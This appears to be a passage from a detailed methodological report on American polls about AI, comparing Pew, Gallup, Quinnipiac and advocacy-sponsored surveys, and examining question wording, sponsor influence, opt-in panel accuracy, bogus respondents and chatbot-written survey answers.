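In the study's most quoted attitude result, 41 percent supported the development of AI and 22 percent opposed it. Respondents first read a definition and five examples of AI in use, drawn from a list that included translation and disease diagnosis. Zhang and Dafoe also cite a 2018 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University in which 77 percent expected AI to have a mostly or very positive impact on how people work and live, and 23 percent expected a negative one. The 2026 polls with no middle option found negative majorities. Opinion has probably worsened since 2018, but we can't tell by how much because the questions were worded differently.

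### When a change over time is real

Pollsters can measure change only by keeping the question the same. Pew has the longest of these series:

| Date | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 2.1 |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 2.5 |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 5.2 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 4.6 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 5.0 |
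| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |

The 2021 question was slightly different, as it began with a definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Roser notes this change when he compares 2021 with 2026. It doesn't undermine his comparison, because the concerned share was almost the same in 2021 and 2022, before and after the wording changed. The share jumped 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the first months after ChatGPT's release, when the wording stayed the same. It has been almost flat since then.

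Other series show more movement over the last year. Gallup found that the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. However, Bentley-Gallup's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* had already put it at 40 percent in 2023, so opinion appears to have turned sharply against AI if the comparison starts in 2025 but hardly changed if it starts in 2023.

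Quinnipiac's polls show the largest recent change. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, April 2025) reported that 44 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 38 percent expected more good, and 18 percent gave no opinion. By March 2026 those figures were 55, 34 and 11 percent. The 11-point rise in pessimism was matched by a seven-point fall in the share with no opinion and a four-point fall in optimism. The margin of error on a change between the two polls is about 4.5 points, so chance could explain the fall in optimism but not the rise in pessimism.

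Quinnipiac kept the wording identical but changed the preceding questions. Judging by the question numbers, interviewers in 2025 had just asked how often people used tools such as ChatGPT and what for, while in 2026 they had asked how excited and how concerned people were, and how far they trusted AI's information. Thinking about useful tools could make people more positive, and thinking about worries could make them more negative. Order effects can reach ten points, as they did with the question about President Bush. Gallup also found a rise over the same year, so some of Quinnipiac's increase is probably real, but the real increase may be smaller than 11 points.

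Quinnipiac changed the wording of its health question between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 59 percent of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm for "medical advances", and in 2026, 43 percent did for "health care". Health care also includes insurance claims and seeing a doctor, so the 16-point drop doesn't necessarily show that opinion changed. Quinnipiac's 2026 release doesn't compare the two figures. It does compare the years for education, where the wording stayed the same and the share expecting more harm rose from 54 to 64 percent.

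Even when a survey question stays the same, what people mean by "AI" can change. In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind. Twenty-nine percent named chatbots, 8 percent named robots or science fiction, and almost nobody named driverless cars, which most people in the 2019 study had counted as AI. A trend since 2021 therefore reflects changes in both people's opinions and what they call AI. It can track how people feel about whatever they call AI at the time, but it can't show that they have changed their minds about any particular technology. Dreksler and colleagues list the shortage of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in this research.

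### Strong feelings and support for policies

Pew's and Gallup's general questions do not measure how strongly people feel. Someone slightly uneasy about AI and someone deeply worried about it can both answer "more concerned than excited". Polls that measure strength find that strongly negative views are more common than strongly positive ones. In the Annenberg survey, 21 percent expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country and 8 percent expected a very positive one.

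Strength also explains why some figures on extreme risks look so far apart. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and he takes this to mean that most Americans believe this risk exists. But 35 of those 73 points come from people who were only somewhat concerned, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely. When the ABC poll asked a month later how high the risk of human extinction was, 33 percent called it high.

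A negative view of AI is also a poor guide to what people want done about it. In the Annenberg survey, 39 percent expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, but 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Even among heavy users of AI, who were evenly divided on its impact, 63 percent wanted the government to do more. Worry about AI does not clearly favor either party. When the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked which party people trusted more to handle AI, 49 percent chose neither, more than for any of the other 12 issues on its list.

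Opinions about policy can also change while overall opinion of AI stays about the same. Annenberg questioned largely the same people in February–March and June–July 2026. The share expecting a negative impact from AI went from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be chance, while opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent.

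## Polls paid for by groups with a position on AI policy

Even neutral pollsters get very different answers about AI when they word the question differently. Campaign groups, trade associations and think tanks commission polls hoping for a particular answer. They can get it without falsifying anything, because they choose the topic, the introduction, the question order, the answer options and the result that goes in the headline. The sponsors below published at least some of their exact questions, so readers can check many of these choices.

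### A Democratic polling firm and its critic

Blue Rose Research, David Shor's polling firm, tests messages for Democrats. In its slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), the firm argues that voters see AI as one more way for the wealthy to get ahead. The slides combine several online surveys but don't name a client or explain any weighting.

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* attacks the slides as campaign messaging that passes for research. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that gets part of its funding from technology companies, so it has a stake in the argument too. It complains that Blue Rose led with an alarming figure on superintelligence and buried a nearly even split on AI's future. Both results are on the tenth slide, along with a third that ITIF doesn't mention:

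| What Blue Rose asked in January 2026 | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic or pessimistic about "the future development of Artificial Intelligence" | 44% | 41% |
| Optimistic or pessimistic about its long-term impact "on society as a whole" | 18% | 39% |
| Whether AI "more intelligent than humans" would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful | 17% | 69% |

The slide's title begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI", and none of the three results appears in the summary at the front, so the complaint that a result was buried is wrong. ITIF picked the most favorable of the three as the result that "reflects actual public sentiment". The first two questions differ by only a few words, yet optimists lead by 3 points in one and trail by 21 in the other. The second question mentions society, which tends to get more negative answers. It also seems to have had a middle option, since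 the three answers on the slide total only 86 percent.

ITIF also claims that the poll primed respondents with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite", but that wording comes from a December survey, and Blue Rose asked the AI questions in separate surveys in January and March. In the December survey, 64 percent chose "Things in America are rigged for the elite" over "Things in America are mostly fair for everyone". The phrase about stacking the deck, which ITIF also quotes, comes from the summary slide, so it could influence readers but not respondents.

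ITIF's criticism of the answer options is stronger. One question asked which priority matters more for the government. The first option was help for workers who lose jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The second was incentives for tech companies to keep innovating, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents chose the first option by 58 to 20 percent. Each option names a drawback, but the first falls on tech companies and the second on workers. A fairer version might have warned that limiting profits could slow growth or help China catch up. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* took the result as a sign that trickle-down economics had lost its appeal, a much broader claim than the question can support.

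Two other figures in the slides deserve more suspicion than ITIF gave them. In the March survey, 56 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52 percent were concerned about a job loss for any reason. Losing a job for any reason includes losing it because of AI, so mentioning AI probably raised concern by itself. According to the summary, 57 percent of Americans find the world too fast to keep up with, but the slides show no such question. The only matching result is the 57 percent who thought AI was advancing too fast.

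The last part of the document reports on videos that Blue Rose tested for their effect on support for Democrats. One script claims, without a source, that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF is right to object to this claim and to say that the document serves a campaign. But the videos were tested in separate experiments, so they can't have changed the poll answers. Blue Rose reuses its material for clients. Its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which carries the name of the campaign group America Is All In, includes the same 64 percent figure near the beginning.

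### How 5 percent became 95 percent

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 US adults in October 2025, days before it released a statement calling for a ban. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results.

Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI", meaning systems far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. They read that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. They also rated lists of reasons for and against development. The lists were not obviously stacked against AI, since 83 percent thought curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, while no more than 64 percent thought any one risk was a good reason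 not to. But if the questionnaire followed the order of the report, people had just considered human extinction when they gave their overall position.

The institute's choice of headline did more to shape the message. The first highlight in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is that only 5 percent support the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". Those 5 percent are the people who wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette also counted people who wanted development through normal business processes as "bought in", which brings the share to 16 percent for superhuman AI and 17 percent for expert-level AI. (Its own executive summary puts the expert-level figure at just under one in ten, which contradicts its later slides.)

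The 5 percent then turned into its mirror image. Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark: "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". For superhuman AI, the 95 percent is roughly made up of:

- 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it;
- 34 percent who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe;
- 16 percent whose views Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous;
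- 11 percent who were content with normal business development;
- 4 percent who gave no clear answer.

The 30 and 34 percent come from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that the institute donates to its publisher. Together they make 64 percent, a clear majority for stopping or delaying superhuman AI. That total summarizes the poll better than either 5 or 95 percent.

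Bryson Gillette states that it reached people by text message and through a panel, and that "All respondents were randomly selected". This could be true even if the panel consists of volunteers, but drawing names at random from such a panel gives a random sample of volunteers, not of Americans. Texting randomly drawn phone numbers would come closer to a random sample of Americans. The report doesn't identify the panel, the source of the phone numbers, the response rate or how many people came from each source. Its margin of error, 2.2 points, is what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 2,000 people (0.98 / √2,000), with no allowance for weighting.

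For *AI Principles* (2026), the Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 on its own principles. The poll had six pairs of statements, and the one closest to the institute's position came first in every pair. In one pair, the statements began "AI must stay under human control" and "AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter". The first was chosen by 77 percent and the second by 11 percent. Few opponents of regulation would choose the second statement's wording to defend their position.

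Another question asked whether respondents agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This is nearly the demand in the October statement. Sixty-nine percent agreed, 9 percent disagreed and 24 percent were not sure. The question did not mention any downside to waiting, so the 69 percent measures support for the campaign's demand when no downside is presented.

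### Who should regulate AI: three polls in one month

In November 2025, some members of Congress wanted to stop states from making their own AI laws, a policy called preemption. Three groups with opposing positions on preemption polled voters about it that month.

TechNet, which describes itself as a "network of tech CEOs and senior executives", wanted a single national AI policy. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult ran, reports that 75 percent of registered voters agree. The survey asked the question twice. The first time, 71 percent chose "A single national development policy around artificial intelligence" over "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence". By then they had already answered questions about China winning the AI race and about how a national standard keeps the US competitive.

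Twelve more items followed, including one on how worried people were that a "fragmented system of AI laws" would help adversaries. Only one item included an argument for letting states lead, and it then asked how worried people were about startups. Respondents were then told that "Sometimes, people change their mind over the course of a survey" and given the same choice again "After learning more". The headline figure, 75 percent, came from this second answer. In a June poll, TechNet had likewise reported what people preferred after learning about AI laws, and the figure was 76 percent.

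The twelve items moved the result by only four points, so they explain little of the 75 percent. The answer options probably mattered more, because TechNet offered no "not sure" and nothing between one policy and fifty. TechNet also claims in a headline finding that 68 percent think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect local authorities to set.

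Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, surveyed 2,257 likely voters in the same week for its *National AI Toplines* (2025). Respondents first answered questions about whether they trusted technology companies and whether those companies had too much influence over AI policy, which may have pushed them the other way. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has warned against preemption, asked about "a military spending bill that would block states from regulating artificial intelligence" in its *Poll*, run with YouGov.

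| Sponsor | Choice offered | For state laws | Against state laws | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Fifty state policies, or one national policy | 29% | 71% | not offered |
| Demand Progress | States should, or should not, make their own AI laws | 52% | 35% | 12% |
| Demand Progress | A federal minimum that states may exceed, or one national standard with no additions | 53% | 34% | 13% |
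| Institute for Family Studies | Oppose, or support, a block on state rules in a military spending bill | 57% | 19% | 24% |

Each sponsor's poll found a majority for its side, but the results don't necessarily conflict. If the TechNet and Demand Progress samples represent the same voters, 71 percent want a national policy and 52 percent want states to be able to make laws. These add up to 123 percent, so at least 23 percent must want both. TechNet's survey supports this reading, because 70 percent agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

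The other two surveys also have problems. The military spending bill may have annoyed people who dislike unrelated additions to such bills, whatever they think of AI. In the Demand Progress survey, only 1,529 people answered the question about a federal minimum, about a third fewer than at the start. If the others dropped out, those who stayed may have cared more about the subject. A sponsor can also try to be fair and be unsure whether it succeeded. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies' account of another of its surveys, reports that the institute aimed for neutral wording but that several respondents complained of a bias towards the AI industry.

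A June 2026 poll offered the missing middle option. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI, 20 percent would let them set their own rules, and 50 percent would let them do so "until Congress passes federal legislation". The institute, which supports binding rules for advanced AI, adds the last two groups and reports that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. TechNet could add the first and third groups and report that 66 percent want state rules to end by the time Congress acts. Both sums are correct, and both majorities depend on the 50 percent who chose the middle option.

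### What the alternative does to support for a ban

The same AI Policy Institute poll shows how much support for a policy depends on the alternative offered. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels about three approaches: no regulation, "guardrails" (mandatory safety measures) and a temporary ban on AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence". When asked to choose between the ban and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When asked to choose between the ban and guardrails, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose guardrails. A campaigner could truthfully cite either figure for the ban. The institute published both, and fairly concluded that voters were rejecting the lack of rules more than they were calling for a ban.

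The AI Policy Institute's best-known comparison is less balanced. Respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent. The institute says its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) lists no drawback for the guardrails option, which is described as preventing bioweapons and loss of human control. The no-regulation option does include a drawback, because users would carry all responsibility for illegal activity.

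Elsewhere in the survey, the institute did include a sentence or two from supporters and from critics with eight proposals, and support was lower, at between 55 and 71 percent. Three statements came with no counterargument, and between 82 and 86 percent agreed with them. The highest figure, 86 percent for a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, is the first number in the report's list of findings. The statements and proposals differ in substance, so the missing counterarguments may not explain the whole gap. Agreement bias would also raise the figures for the three statements, because the survey asked people only whether they agreed.

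The institute reports that it tested several framings by splitting its sample. The published results list a smaller number of respondents for each question that only some people saw, but not for these policy questions. This suggests that everyone answered every version. If so, people may have tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers. According to one chart title, every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but another chart in the report shows 61 percent for government-led standards and 49 percent for international coordination.

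The institute defends its methods with a 2023 study in which YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions and got similar results. YouGov used identical wording, so the study is evidence that the institute's panels are about as good as YouGov's, but it can't show whether a question was slanted. On a general question about AI, 56 percent were more concerned than excited, close to Pew's figure for the same month, but 18 percent were more excited than concerned, twice Pew's share.

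### Briefing respondents and repeating questions

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to limit the effect of wording by giving people both sides of a debate, in material that experts on each side review in advance. For its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults from opt-in panels read a briefing on AI's benefits and dangers. They then considered a proposal to require AI programs to pass tests before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. They rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order, before giving their own view. The first opposing argument draws on a submission that ITIF published on its website.

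Between 77 and 84 percent found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59 and 69 percent found each opposing argument convincing. Most people were therefore somewhat persuaded by both sides, and 79 percent ultimately favored the proposal while 20 percent opposed it. In February 2024, Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put the same arguments to 3,610 registered voters and found 80.5 percent in favor. All five opposing arguments were 3 to 10 points less convincing in 2024 than in 2025, but the final vote was nearly the same.

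The totals were nearly identical, but Republican support rose from 76 to 84 percent while Democratic support fell from 88 to 81. The party holding the White House had changed between the two polls, and people may trust federal testing more when their own party is in charge. The two samples also came from different sources, which may account for some of the shift.

The Maryland format can still influence answers. The supporting arguments include vivid cases, such as people who lost wages and homes after a program wrongly accused them of fraud, while the opposing arguments are mostly general. A supporting argument always comes first, and the final question has no "not sure" option. Respondents who have spent 20 minutes on a briefing also know more than most voters, so the result shows what people might think after a fair debate, which may differ from what they think now. But 79 percent support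 after five opposing arguments is much stronger evidence of public backing than the AI Policy Institute's 78 percent, since its respondents saw no opposing arguments.

Another way to check a poll is to have someone else ask its question in more neutral words. In spring 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a pause on some kinds of AI research, which an open letter from technology leaders had demanded. Depending on the version of the question, 58 to 61 percent supported a pause and 19 to 23 percent opposed it. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group close to effective altruism, repeated the question that April with 2,444 US adults. One YouGov version had mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, but Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed and added that others disagreed. Its poll found 51 percent in support, 25 percent opposed and 20 percent neutral.

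Support fell by 7 to 10 points but remained twice as large as opposition. The more neutral wording may not be the only cause. One of the YouGov versions had already included an opposing argument, and 60 percent of respondents still supported a pause while 21 percent opposed it. Rethink Priorities also used a different panel, and some people who would otherwise have supported a pause may have chosen its neutral option.

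### What a sponsor's position predicts

In all three November polls, the result on preemption matched the sponsor's position. Most voters had probably thought little about which level of government should regulate AI, and there were several reasonable ways to divide the options, so sponsors had a lot of freedom in writing the question.

When polls ask whether government should do more about AI, the sponsor has less effect on which side gets the majority. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, the Maryland surveys, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute all found majorities for more oversight. On this question, the sponsor's choices mainly affect the size of the majority and which proposal it seems to support. TechNet's November survey asked only who should make the rules, a question on which its side could win, and not whether voters wanted more or less regulation. The choice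 of topic is the hardest kind of influence to spot, because readers will find nothing wrong with the published questions.

These comparisons can't show how many points a sponsor adds, because the sponsor, the wording and the sample all changed together. Poll results can also differ widely when no sponsor has an obvious motive to influence them. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 55 percent were in favor. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question three months later and got 70 percent. That 15-point gap is larger than the one between the YouGov and Rethink Priorities results on a pause. Sponsors may also leave unfavorable polls unpublished, and outsiders can't tell how many.

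A pollster with no stake in preemption could measure the effect of the wording by giving the TechNet and Demand Progress questions to random halves of one sample. Any difference between the original polls' results that the wording didn't explain would come from who answered, what they had read beforehand and which polls the sponsors chose to publish.

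## Where online respondents come from, and whether they are real

Most groups that commission AI polls buy access to respondents. The AI Policy Institute got its 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 from Cint Exchange, a marketplace where panel companies sell access to their members. Other pollsters run their own panels of volunteers or of people they picked at random. The kind of panel has little effect on some AI poll results and a large effect on others.

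### Recruited by post, picked from volunteers, or bought

The finding that 17 percent of US adults expect AI to be good for the country comes from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, which people can join only by invitation. Pew recruits from the Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90 to 98 percent of the population. As McClain and colleagues describe, Pew mails a letter and a small advance payment to a random sample of households and asks the adult with the next birthday to join.

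In August 2024 Pew invited 5,961 panel members to its survey on AI, and 5,410 answered, a response rate of 91 percent. That leaves out everyone who ignored the letter or later quit the panel. Pew's cumulative response rate, which counts them, is 3 percent:

cumulative rate = share who joined × share who stayed × share who answered this survey

The last share is 0.91, so the first two multiply to about 3.3 percent. Nearly all the nonresponse therefore happened before Pew asked anyone about AI.

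The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, draw respondents for their polls from a similar panel called AmeriSpeak. According to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), 24.9 percent of households joined and 29.7 percent of the invited members completed the July survey. Multiplying the two gives the reported cumulative rate of 7.4 percent. That calculation does not separately account for members who quit, so the gap between 7.4 and 3 percent may overstate the difference between the panels.

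YouGov recruits volunteers and tries to correct for that afterwards. Its best-known method is matching. It draws a random target sample from a high-quality source, such as a large census survey, and then looks in its own panel for the volunteer who most resembles each person in the target. A volunteer of the same age, sex, race and education stands in for someone who never joined, which works if the two also think alike.

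For its spring 2026 poll on AI, YouGov (2026) selected 1,099 adult citizens from its panel and weighted them by demographics, region, party, voter registration and past votes. The weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so the answers of one respondent counted 98 times as much as those of another. The usual formula for the precision lost to uneven weights, called the design effect, is:

design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights)² = 1 + 0.809² = 1.65

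margin = 0.98 / √1,099 × √1.65 = 3.8 points

YouGov reports exactly that margin. With weighting, its 1,099 respondents give about as much information as 660 would without it. Probability panels lose a similar amount of precision, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer survey. For volunteers, though, the margin also depends on the weighting having removed every important difference between them and the public.

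The third kind of sample can be hard to trace. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a one-page set of results from 1,007 likely voters, questioned "over web panels" on 15 and 16 September 2026. When asked what they prioritize in AI, 76 percent chose safety and 12 percent innovation, while 55 percent thought that Donald Trump puts innovation first. The document names neither a sponsor nor a vendor. Its layout and description of methods closely resemble those of polls published by the AI Policy Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Demand Progress, and the AI Policy Institute's June poll even had the same sample size and weighting variables. These similarities aren't enough to identify the sponsor, because the three groups may share a pollster or a piece of software.

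### Testing panels against known facts

Nobody knows the true share of Americans who worry about AI, so researchers test panels on questions whose answers are known from official records or large government surveys. Mercer and Lau (2023) did this for Pew in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. In the summer of 2021 they asked 29,937 adults the same questions, about 5,000 from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources, and compared the results with 28 benchmarks on subjects such as voting, health, work and family. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

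| | Probability panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all adults | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Average error, ages 18 to 29 | 3.6 points | 11.2 points |
| Average error, Hispanic adults | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions, all adults | 1–2% | 8% |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 | 1–2% | 15% |
| The same, Hispanic adults | 1–2% | 19% |

Most of the errors in the opt-in samples came from too many respondents answering yes. The samples overstated the share of adults on food stamps by 16 percentage points, on Social Security by 15 and on unemployment benefits by 10. Many respondents claimed to receive at least three of four types of benefit, a combination that almost nobody has. Pew calls these people "bogus respondents" and attributes much of the error to them.

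Pew Research Center weighted all six samples on 12 variables, including religion and how often people go online, according to its slides. Weighting can correct the mix of ages in a sample, but it can't correct false answers. Most methods for correcting volunteer samples assume that the answers are accurate, according to *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024).

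The opt-in sample bought from a marketplace had the largest average error, at 6.4 points, and a blend of sources had the smallest, at 5.0. Because there was only one sample of each type, this is weak evidence against marketplaces in general. The fieldwork also predates ChatGPT, so vendors have since had time to improve their checks and respondents have new ways to cheat.

### Rare experiences and small groups

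Suppose that some respondents say yes to everything and the rest tell the truth:

measured share = share of truthful respondents × true share + share who always say yes

The table uses Pew's figures of 8 percent for all adults and 15 percent for adults under 30. This is a worst case, since someone who says yes ten times out of 16 doesn't always say yes.

| True share | Measured, if 8% always say yes | Measured, if 15% always say yes |
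|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 17.2% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 57.5% |

Bogus respondents shift a figure near 50% by a few points, but they can make a rare experience look five or eight times as common as it is. The AI questions most at risk are about things few people have experienced, such as losing a job to AI, falling in love with a chatbot or using AI to build a weapon. A question about whether people are more concerned or excited about AI is at much less risk.

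In a spring 2026 YouGov survey, 2 percent of respondents said they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI. That is about 22 people, or roughly five million when projected onto the whole country. Respondents could tick five kinds of people affected (a friend, an acquaintance, a relative, a colleague or themselves). Anyone who ticked all five would be included in the 2 percent, so encouragingly, no more than 2 percent can have done that, well below Pew's 8 percent. YouGov's panel may be cleaner than the ones Pew tested, or careless people may treat a list differently from a yes-or-no question. Even so, with so few people reporting a loss, a handful of false answers could account for much of the 2 percent.

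Opt-in polls are also weak on small groups. Pew examined this problem in 2024 in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young adults and Hispanic adults*. An opt-in poll by YouGov for The Economist had found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the question, 3 percent of that age group agreed. In an earlier Pew test, 12 percent of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

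Polls about AI seem to show a similar problem. The AI Policy Institute calls age "the widest demographic split" in its June poll, in which young people were by far the least worried. Annenberg's probability panel showed the opposite pattern that summer, though on a different question.

| Age group (AI Policy Institute / Annenberg) | AI Policy Institute: more concerned than excited | Annenberg: AI's impact on the US will be negative |
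|---|---|---|
| 18–34 / 18–29 | 41% | 47% |
| 35–49 / 30–49 | 50% | 42% |
| 50–64 | 53% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 73% | 30% |

Both columns could be right, because a person can be concerned about AI and still expect its harms and benefits to balance. But Pew also asked its panel nearly the same question as the AI Policy Institute in June. It found that 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, against 52 percent of all adults. If 15 percent of the institute's young respondents gave false answers and none of those answers was "concerned", a true 55 percent would appear as 47. Chance, the wider age band and the difference between likely voters and all adults would have to explain the remaining six points. False answers from the young also can't explain the 73 percent among the oldest. The institute's overall 56 percent looks sound, but its finding that young people are much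 less worried than their elders needs support from a probability sample before anyone bases a campaign on it.

YouGov's poll shows a similar but smaller gap. In spring, 30 percent of its respondents under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 9 percent of Annenberg's expected a positive impact on the country. Among people over 65, the figures were 31 percent for YouGov and 21 percent for Annenberg.

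Opt-in samples are most tempting for surveys of small groups. Pew Research Center notes that reaching enough members of a small group through a probability panel can be particularly costly, and that opt-in vendors advertise their ability to supply many interviews.

### Professional respondents, fake respondents and executives

Some people, known as professional respondents, join several panels and constantly answer surveys for the money. Many users of survey data worry about them, but the evidence that they harm data quality is fairly weak. *Internet Panels, Professional Respondents, and Data Quality* (Matthijsse, de Leeuw and Hox, 2015) examined 19 Dutch online panels, identified a distinct group of professional respondents, and concluded that they were not a great threat to data quality. The study compared only people who had volunteered for panels, so it can't show how professional respondents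 or other panel members differ from people who never join one.

Members of probability panels are repeat respondents too. Of the 1,320 people in Annenberg's summer survey, 1,241 had also taken part in the spring. Their answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position and 0 that the first answer did not help predict the second. People clicking at random would push the correlation towards zero. A poll that buys a new sample every time can't check for random answers in this way.

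Fake respondents are a more serious problem. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New Hampshire announced charges against eight people linked to two survey data suppliers, Op4G and Slice. Prosecutors alleged that they conspired to bill clients about $10 million for fraudulent market research data, some of it from people paid to pose as genuine respondents. A case involving two companies doesn't show how common such fraud is, but it does show that a buyer can pay an established supplier and still not know who answered.

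Surveys of executives are especially exposed, because the people they want are scarce and usually have to vouch for themselves. For a survey for IBM in November 2023, Morning Consult (2023) questioned 2,342 IT professionals through a network of online providers. To qualify, people had to work full-time as a manager or above, at a company with more than 1,000 employees, and know something about how the company used IT. Suppose that 2 percent of a general panel truly meet such conditions, and that 8 percent of the panel will claim to meet any condition. Among those who pass the screening questions, the share of false respondents is then:

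0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02) = 81 percent

If 20 percent of the panel truly qualify, the share falls to 30 percent. Real surveys should do much better, since vendors can invite people whose job they already have on file, hide which answer qualifies and remove careless respondents. But the rarer the job, the more the result depends on those checks. A survey of "senior AI decision-makers" needs to explain how respondents' jobs were confirmed, and a large sample doesn't make up for leaving that out.

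### Answers written by AI

Chatbots have made it easy to answer a survey without thinking about it. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked participants on Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, whether they had ever used AI to help with written survey answers, and 34 percent said they had. Because the question covered any past use, the share of AI-written answers in any one survey could be much lower. Some people may also have been reluctant to admit using AI.

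Much less is known about multiple-choice questions, which produce nearly all the figures in AI polls and leave no text to examine. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI system to take surveys, and it passed 99.8 percent of the standard attention checks. He also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 election. He did not measure how many respondents in real polls are machines.

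This kind of fraud matters most in polls of close elections, where a few fake answers can change who leads. In the *Trump and AI* poll, about 765 people chose safety and 121 chose innovation, so somebody would have to add about 644 fake answers for innovation to draw level. A small number of machine answers would distort estimates of rare behaviors and results for groups of 200 people more than a lopsided result like this one.

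Chatbot use may distort written answers in a way that is harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues found that AI-written text was more uniform than what people write themselves. If many respondents ask a chatbot what worries people about AI, the survey will partly measure the worries that chatbots typically list. This is less of a concern for O'Donovan's survey of AI authors, because respondents weren't paid and so had little reason to cheat.

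Prolific has responded by adding a tool that flags written answers a machine probably produced, while other vendors openly sell machine answers. The website that carries YouGov's *Do you approve or disapprove of the way Donald Trump is handling artificial intelligence?* (2026), a daily poll question, also advertises Parallax, a product in which "AI twins answer all your questions instantly" and live panelists check the results within 30 minutes. The twins may be useful for testing an advertisement, but they are a poor substitute for live respondents in polls about AI, because they were presumably trained on people's earlier answers and opinion can change quickly, as it did on local data centers in 2026.

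### Where cheap samples do well

Opt-in polls often give results close to those of random samples on broad questions. In a YouGov poll from around the start of June 2026, 65 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported 64 percent from AP-NORC in October. In March, a Quinnipiac University (2026) phone poll found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and YouGov found 64 percent at about the same time. YouGov's online form had a "not sure" option, which 18 percent chose, and that could easily account for the difference.

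The anonymous September poll also compares reasonably well with other polls. Among its respondents, 37 percent approved of Trump's performance as president and 61 percent disapproved. Later that month, AP-NORC (2026) found 31 percent approving and 69 percent disapproving among all adults, a group that includes many people who seldom vote. On AI, 19 percent of the anonymous poll's respondents approved of his policy and 52 percent disapproved, while UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 23 percent thought he had handled AI well and 57 percent poorly.

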